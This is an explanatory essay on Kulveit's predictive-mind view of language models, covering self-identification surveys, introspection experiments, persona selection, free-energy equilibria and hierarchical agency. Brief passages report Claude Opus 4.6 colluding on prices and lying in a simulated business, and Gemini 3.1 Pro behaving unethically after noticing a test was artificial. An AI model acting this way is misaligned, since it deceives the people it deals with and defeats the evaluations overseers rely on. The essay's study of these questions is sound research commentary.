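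Alec Tschantz, also commenting on the April post, objected that a system that outputs probabilities is different from one whose internal states encode a probability distribution. Most active inference models are of the second kind, with an explicit guess q(s) about hidden states of the world. A language model visibly outputs only a distribution over tokens. Another commenter answered that a language model's internal states do encode a model of the world, citing a network trained on moves in the board game Othello that had learned to represent the board. The Othello result shows that the network represents hidden states, but not that it updates those representations as the free energy formula requires.

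### Models that give the wrong name

In 2024 Kulveit derived a testable prediction from the loosest of the three routes. If a model learns what an AI assistant is from internet text, and most of the text about AI assistants is about ChatGPT, the model should infer that it is most likely ChatGPT. He thought this was already happening.

*Some models don't identify with their official name* (March 2026) tested 102 models with 32 prompts such as "What is your name?", in English and Chinese, without instructions that revealed the answer. Thirty-eight models claimed at least once to be a different model. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so 77% of the time, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which tends to call itself Claude, did so 39% of the time. A larger follow-up, *Who do LLMs self identify as*, asked 190 models short questions in eight languages. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but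 only 8% of all answers were wrong, and the median model gave a wrong name less than 1% of the time.

Both posts mention active inference as part of the explanation, along with the more mundane practice of distillation, in which companies train models on the outputs of competitors' models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation fits Moonshot's Kimi models well, because when Kimi K2 and K2.5 give a wrong name, it is Claude 95–100% of the time. It is a weaker explanation for why Claude Opus 4.8 misnames itself only in Chinese, or why Perceptron Mk1 gives a wrong name in 88% of answers, using more than a dozen different identities. According to a commenter on the March post, some models trained on text from before 2022 claim to be Siri or Alexa, which suggests that a model without better evidence adopts the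 identity of whatever assistant appears in its training text.

These results support the idea that models infer who they are from what they have read. They are not evidence of growing self-knowledge, because the models infer the wrong identity. Distillation does return AI outputs to training, but they train a different company's model rather than the one that produced them.

### Experiments on self-knowledge

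A better test is whether a model can predict its own behaviour more accurately than an outsider with the same data can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second letter, without producing the answer first. Before training on this task, models did no better than guessing the most common result. Training GPT-4o on examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new kinds of task from 32.6% to 49.4%. A second model trained on the same examples predicted the first less accurately than the first predicted itself. GPT-4o, for example, was 17 percentage points less accurate at predicting Llama 3 70B than Llama was. This is close to what one would expect from Kulveit's theory, because training a model on its own behaviour improved its self-knowledge by more than the data alone can explain. But the method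 failed on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a long story.

Other experiments test whether a model can notice a change to its internal state. Lindsey added the representation of a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, including Kulveit, ran a harder version of this test on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in *Latent Introspection* (2026). They injected a concept only while the model processed an earlier part of the conversation, then removed the injection before asking about it. The probability of a "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt included a document explaining how such detection could work, these figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8%.

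The effect of the document is hard to interpret. It lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Injections also shifted Qwen's answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Qwen identified some of the nine concepts far more often than chance, which random disturbance would not explain, but it never identified cats or bread. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models often detect that something is wrong without identifying what, and then guess a common word like "apple".

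The most informative result for Kulveit's theory is that the ability to detect injections appeared only after pretraining. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 27B, after pretraining alone, reported an injection in about 40% of trials that had one and 42% of trials that did not. The study then tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. After fine-tuning on good answers, the model still could not tell trials with an injection from trials without one. It began to do so only after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. In a controlled comparison with 5,000 such pairs, preference training brought the detection rate 14.4 percentage points above the false-alarm rate, while training on the preferred answers alone left it 13.5 points below.

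Pure prediction therefore does not seem to produce this ability in a usable form, as Kulveit would expect. But preference training on a fixed set of pairs does not show a model the effects of its actions either, so the study does not support his explanation that self-knowledge comes from a closed loop. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) also suggests that the ability comes from later training. Ackerman told models that their previous answer, which they couldn't see, was wrong, and asked for a different one. To succeed, a model has to work out what it would have said. Only three models, all from OpenAI, did this on both question sets in a way that simpler strategies could not explain.

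### Prediction or reinforcement learning

Language models now behave much more like agents than they did in 2023. In a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 acted over many steps and responded to the results. It colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. This change is not clearly a success for Kulveit, because *Predictive Minds* made a more specific claim. It proposed that a drive to change the world could come from minimizing prediction error alone, with no deliberate effort to make models agent-like. Developers have made that effort, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for what its actions achieve. Reinforcement learning also feeds the results of a model's actions back into its training, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledged, but it optimizes reward rather than prediction error.

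In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) present Anthropic's version of the argument that a language model's agency comes mostly from prediction. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, including their goals and plans. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, most of the agency was already present in the predicted characters, and training can reuse it more easily than it can build a new kind. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. Networks have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning without any human examples, so agency does not require predicting human text. Reinforcement learning on a larger scale may therefore add agency that does not come from the characters.

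One of their experiments bears directly on Kulveit's idea that wishes and expectations mix. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user says the model will get a task it likes if a coin lands heads and a harmful task if the coin lands tails. Asked to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the outcome it preferred. Before later training, the same model gave each side about 50%. The bias looks like wishful thinking in a predictor, and it resembles the effect of a fixed prior. But it appeared with later training, and a general tendency to steer away from harmful text could also produce it.

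A cleaner test would continuously train two copies of a model without any reward, each on text from a different community of users. Only the first copy's outputs would reach its community. Kulveit's theory predicts that this community's text would drift toward the model's predictions, and that the model would become better at recognizing its own influence.

### Characters and self-prediction

Kulveit wrote *A Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology* (December 2024) with Claude and described it as closer to psychology than to neuroscience. The surface layer consists of reflexes such as stock refusals. Beneath it is a character, which stays consistent because acting out of character would be improbable, just as Gandalf is unlikely to recommend that Gondor industrialize. The deepest layer is the predictive machinery, which models the user as well as the character. Kulveit's "pet idea" is that this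 layer could itself become aware of its situation by noticing its own effects in its input. Safety tests that examine only the character might then miss this awareness. He offered no evidence that this has happened, and said that no tools exist to verify a model of this kind.

In a June 2025 essay written with Claude Opus 4, he added people to the loop. Users approach an AI with assumptions about what it is, the AI adapts to those assumptions, and their conversations enter the training data. If people expect an isolated self that fears being shut down, they may create one. The training half of this loop has experimental support. In a 2026 study cited by Marks and colleagues, Tice and colleagues added more descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AIs to pretraining data and got assistants that behaved correspondingly better or worse.

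Anthropic's persona selection model and Kulveit's account both start from prediction and treat text about AI as important, but they differ over what happens next. In the persona selection model, training narrows down which character the Assistant is. *The Artificial Self* objects that this would describe a person poorly, because people have evidence about their past behaviour and can reflect on it. A self-model based on such evidence can change as more accumulates, so it need not match any character in the original text.

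*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (July 2026) goes further and tries to define agency in terms of prediction alone. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the predictor holds it, such as "I grab that glass of water". A goal is a belief that the predictor considers probable and that depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". The post applies this to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which sometimes recognizes that a test scenario is artificial and behaves unethically anyway. It argues that a system with stable preferences should not do this, but a predictor might if bad behaviour best completes the story. Gemini may also have regarded the test as a game in which its actions could cause no harm.

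The definition of a goal can exclude ambitions. A future Olympic champion probably did not expect a medal when they started training, so winning one would not count as a goal. The post suggests that a strong bias toward the belief "I will win" could make other beliefs, such as those about diet and exercise, adjust to fit it. But that bias is effectively the fixed prior again, so Byrnes's objection that people can want what they do not expect still applies. The definition is also too broad, because it includes expected side effects. Someone who walks to work every day expects to wear out their shoes, and this depends on their walking, but it is not why they walk.

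## Interacting agents with limited computing power, and agents made of agents

Kulveit worried that giving the parts of a mind more computing power would upset the balance between them. The same question arises for any group. Suppose several people, companies or AI assistants, each with limited time to think, have settled into a way of dealing with one another. Would they carry on as before if they all became better at thinking?

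### Free-energy equilibria

Game theory's central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. It assumes that players always find their best reply. *Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak et al., 2024), which Kulveit co-wrote with seven others, proposes a version for players who may not find it.

In their framework, each agent has beliefs about how the future will unfold. A second, deliberately biased probability model represents the agent's preferences by giving high probability to the futures it wants. The biased model works like a fixed prior over whole courses of events. The agent minimizes a free energy that captures how far its beliefs diverge from this model. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) summarizes a free-energy equilibrium as one in which all the agents are minimizing their expected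 free energy at once. Hyland and colleagues relate these equilibria to existing game-theoretic concepts, and allow agents to differ in how rational they are and to have false models of the world.

A simpler model of a single choice shows where limited computing power comes in. An agent has default probabilities p₀(a) for its possible actions a, and moving away from them takes effort. It chooses new probabilities q(a) to maximize

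(average of U(a) under q) − (1/β) × KL(q || p₀)

Here U(a) is the value of an action, KL is the same measure of divergence as in the free energy formula, and a higher β means that effort is penalized less, so the agent is less bounded. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) derives the solution, in which q(a) is proportional to p₀(a) × exp(βU(a)). At β = 0 the agent keeps to its defaults, and as β grows it concentrates on the best action. The agent would choose the same probabilities if it had no utility function and just minimized its divergence from a biased model proportional to the same expression, so a preference can take the form of a prediction. Tishby and colleagues (2015) add that a planner can follow such a rule exactly by random sampling, without searching through every option.

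The following example is an illustration and does not come from Hyland and colleagues. Two hunters choose separately between a stag and a hare. Each gets 4 if both hunt the stag, 0 for hunting it alone, and 3 for a hare. If each correctly expects the other to hunt the stag with probability p, the stag is worth 4p on average. With even defaults, the rule becomes

p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(4p − 3)))

| β | p | Chance that both hunt the stag | Average payoff per hunter |
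|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 25% | 2.5 |
| 1 | about 0.06 | under 1% | 2.8 |
| 5, one stable outcome | near 0 | near 0% | 3.0 |
| 5, the other | about 0.99 | 98% | 4.0 |

At β = 0 the hunters choose at random. When β is slightly higher, each sees that a partner who turns up half the time is too unreliable and leans towards hares, which makes hunting the stag even less worthwhile for the other. Cooperation nearly disappears, although the hunters do slightly better because they waste fewer trips. The cooperative outcome becomes possible only once β passes about 3.6. At β = 5, hunters who initially expect p to be above roughly 0.83 end up near 0.99, and those who expect less end up near 0. As β grows without limit, the two stable outcomes approach the game's two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, in which both hunt the stag or both hunt hares.

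The balance can change even when everyone improves equally, and where it ends up can depend on history. If β rises gradually from 0 to 5, the hunters stay with hares because that outcome remains stable. Unequal improvement hurts the hunter left behind. If one hunter moves to β = 5 while the other keeps choosing at random, the improved hunter almost always takes a hare. That hunter's average payoff rises from 2.5 to 3.0, and the other's falls from 2.5 to 1.5.

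False beliefs can help in this game. If each hunter wrongly expects the other to always hunt the stag, each hunts it 73% of the time at β = 1. Their average payoff is then 2.9, slightly more than they get with accurate expectations.

Hyland and colleagues study cooperation by contrasting free-energy equilibria with the outcomes when agents minimize their free energy jointly. They extend concepts from mechanism design, the study of rules under which self-interested players produce good outcomes. In the hunting example at β = 1, hunters who minimized their combined free energy would each hunt the stag about 99% of the time, compared with 6% when they choose separately. A suitable rule could close most of this gap. If a hunter who takes a hare while the other waits for the stag has to hand over 2, the term 4p − 3 becomes 4p − 1, and p settles near 0.94.

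Choosing between equilibria remains an open problem. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* warns that a group may converge on an equilibrium in which a few agents control the others in ways that harm them, and it leaves to future work the question of what makes one equilibrium better for society. Kulveit told Filan that ACS had also run experiments in which language models negotiated with one another and aggregated their preferences, in toy settings such as selling cars. A buyer's AI assistant should not obey everyone it talks to. It should be able to refuse if the seller's bot tells it that this is an amazing deal and it must buy now.

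### When a group is an agent

Kulveit's most ambitious project is a theory of hierarchical agency, in which agents are made of other agents, as a company is made of departments and the departments of people. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) gives one reason why such structures might exist. When each unit has limited processing capacity, specialists work more efficiently because they focus on fewer tasks, but they need other units to coordinate them. This explains the division of labour, but not what it means for a composite agent to want something from its parts.

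Kulveit decides whether a group is an agent by drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three stances for predicting a system. The physical stance uses the laws of physics, the design stance uses what the system is supposed to do, and the intentional stance treats it as having beliefs and desires. Kulveit calls something an agent if its description in the intentional stance is short and efficient. For example, "the cat is chasing the mouse" describes the cat's behavior in a few words, while a physical description would be enormous. A corporation easily qualifies as an agent, but a crowd in a shopping mall probably doesn't, because it has no unified decision-making.

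Hierarchical agency requires at least two levels that both count as agents. When a commenter on *Hierarchical Agency* asked whether the key question was still the alignment of whatever is at the top, Kulveit replied that the direction from part to whole is independent of power, so the upper level need not be the stronger one. For example, a university's Tea Appreciation Society is a superagent, an agent composed of its members, but not a powerful one.

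Kulveit uses cults to show what current theories miss. Cult members become somewhat robotic and carry out a strategy that benefits the cult, so the whole gains agency at the expense of its parts. But the members approve of what they do, and their utility functions now match the cult's. An economist who checked only whether everyone was getting what they wanted would find nothing wrong. A family that works well also has some agency of its own, but its members can do more because they belong to it. Agency can also shift from the whole to its parts until the superagent falls apart. Cancer is a related failure, in which one part stops cooperating with the rest of the body.

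The hunting example has the same limitation. The gap between separate and joint minimization gives a rough measure of whether two hunters act as one agent. At β = 1 without the penalty, they behave nothing like a single agent that minimizes their combined free energy, but with the penalty they come fairly close. The gap would also close if one hunter brainwashed the other into caring only about stags for the team, so the measure can't distinguish a cult from a family. A theory that distinguishes them would need to account for how much agency each member has kept.

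### What the theory would have to do

Kulveit sets three requirements for a mathematics of hierarchical agency:

- The whole and its parts must be the same type of object, so that the theory is scale-free and can treat a group of groups in the same way.
- It must be expressive enough for real situations, including conflict between levels and exploitation of one level by another.
- Its objects must have something like beliefs and goals, including goals about other levels, such as a corporation's wish for more loyal employees.

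Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences, for example by voting. It describes how the parts influence the whole, but the result is typically a decision or a contract, which is a different type of object from the voters. It also can't easily express what a corporation wants its employees to become.

Markets do better, because traders set prices and prices change what traders do. Filan mentioned two models of bounded reasoning built this way, logical inductors and bounded rational inductive agents, in which many simple sub-agents bet or bid against one another. Kulveit thought these were good models but that buying and selling was too narrow a form of interaction. He said that letting participants make even a few deals outside the market changes the dynamics, and he wanted models that could also describe people who sabotage themselves. He also worried that richer or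 less bounded sub-agents would push out the others. Filan noted that bounded rational inductive agents only work because every sub-agent keeps receiving some money, so even one that has lost a million times can bid again.

Cartesian frames, which Scott Garrabrant developed, describe different ways to divide the world into an agent and its environment. Kulveit liked the approach, but its objects represent actions and have no goals, so one cannot use it to express a statement like "The cult wants its members to be more cultish."

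Kulveit likes mathematics close to active inference because it expresses everything as roughly one type, beliefs. For example, a company's belief that its employees are loyal could work as a goal about the level below. In the versions closest to neuroscience, predictions and control also flow in both directions between levels. Using one type means mixing beliefs and goals, which Byrnes rejects as a description of the brain, but a mathematical language for groups could be useful even if he is right.

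In May 2024 Kulveit told Filan that he "would not claim we are there yet". He called the project a moonshot and compared it to inventing game theory, which took some of the best mathematicians of the last century. That November, he said the formalism was still missing. Free-energy equilibria do not supply it, because they describe the individual agents but don't treat the group as another agent with beliefs about its members.

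Others have since come closer to treating groups directly. *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics* (Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues, 2026) combines the free energy principle with game theory to explain collective behaviour without central coordination. In *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026), every possible coalition C has a value v(C), and minimizing a collective free energy makes the coalition's probability proportional to exp(βv(C)). This is the hunters' choice rule applied to groups. But v(C) is just a number. To meet Kulveit's first and third requirements, the coalition would have to be an agent too, with beliefs and wishes about its members.

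### Why it might matter for AI

Corporations and states currently rely on human brains for most of their thinking, which gives them a practical reason to treat people reasonably well. Kulveit expects them to move more of this work to AI. They could then continue as agents while the people in them lost their bargaining power. He compared this to countries rich in oil or diamonds, which he expects to be less democratic on average because the state depends less on its citizens. Filan raised Norway and Australia as counterexamples. Kulveit answered that countries that had decent institutions before they found the resources may develop differently, and that single countries are weak evidence about an average. A theory of hierarchical agency might let people specify what it means for a superagent to be kind to members it no longer needs, though it would not stop the shift to AI.

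A commenter on *Hierarchical Agency* doubted that mathematics was the right tool, since people who study economies, nations and minds use it for parts of their subject but seldom for the whole. Kulveit replied that a mathematical specification should hold up better as AI becomes more intelligent. He compared training a model to minimize a KL divergence with telling it in words to become less surprised by what it reads and rewarding it for complying. Heavy training on the second objective would probably produce something pathological, because the model's understanding of "surprised" is unlikely to stay stable. He thinks current methods that rely on words like "honesty" work mostly because they change the model so little. This is a reason to want a formalism, but no reason to think that one exists.

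Another commenter, drawing on physics, warned against expecting the same interactions at every scale, since symmetries can break completely between the micro and macro levels. Kulveit requires only the same type of object at each level, which is a somewhat weaker condition because two objects of the same type can still behave very differently.

### Other attempts

A LessWrong reviewer of *Hierarchical Agency* agreed that someone should work out when a system of agents counts as a single agent, but was not fully convinced by the hierarchical frame. The right answer might even remove the worry that humans are made of conflicting parts, if it showed that we can treat a person as a single agent anyway.

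The reviewer offered an admittedly simplistic model in which a decision is intentional if some beliefs and some utility function would make it the uniquely best choice. Suppose two agents can each show heads, show tails or toss a coin. If both toss, each agent is intentional, because tossing is the best choice for someone who believes an opponent can anticipate a choice of heads or tails. The pair is not intentional, because it could simply show whichever result it liked best. If both agents show a definite face, the pair is intentional.

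That is too broad for Kulveit's purposes. Two strangers who each happened to show heads would count as a collective agent, because some utility function always ranks what they did highest. Dennett's test would exclude them, because talking about what the pair wants doesn't shorten the description of what they did.

AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a related attempt in *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency* (2025). He treats an agent as a coalition of cooperating sub-agents and looks for a theory that combines expected-utility maximization with active inference. The sub-agents might form predictions through prediction markets, choose actions through auctions and settle values by voting. Kulveit's complaint that markets allow too little interaction applies to the prediction markets and auctions, and his complaint about social choice applies to the voting, unless the combination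 does more than its components. Ngo prefers the term "coalitional" to "hierarchical" because a theory with three layers doing three different things is hierarchical but not scale-free, whereas coalitions usually divide into smaller coalitions.

One commenter raised a more basic objection, that a single human mind is very poorly modelled as several agents. The commenter thought this idea was more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, and that the components of the first human-level AIs won't be agents either. Kulveit expects those AIs to be composite in much the way a mind is. If the commenter is right, the theory wouldn't apply to individual minds, though a theory would still be needed for companies and states.

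### Active inference as a design for safer AI

Some researchers want to build AI on active inference because they expect it to be safer. *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (2025) proposes a hierarchy of agents that state their beliefs and preferences separately in ordinary language, so that people can inspect them. The agents take into account how much computation they use when they minimize free energy, and the system's modular structure is supposed to make it safe. Da Costa and colleagues, including Gavenčiak, who works with Kulveit at ACS, instead suggest agents that learn a good model of the world, including a model of what people prefer.

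Kulveit was at first much more pessimistic about such systems. In 2018 he remarked that an active inference agent without limits on its computation would be "a fearsome monster". This makes sense under the theory, because an agent with unlimited computing power would rarely have to revise a prediction. A slightly wrong fixed prior would then become a slightly wrong goal that nothing could resist.

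The 2025 design limits its agents' computation, so the remark is not a direct objection to it. But developers have strong commercial reasons to relax such limits, and the hunter example shows that behaviour at one level of β is a poor guide to behaviour at another. The design also depends on separating beliefs from preferences, which Kulveit thinks a predictive mind tends to mix. An agent could list the two separately even if the process that produced both lists still mixed them. Inferring that a hierarchy is safe because its modules are safe would also require a theory of how the goals of the parts determine the goals of the whole, which Kulveit says is missing.
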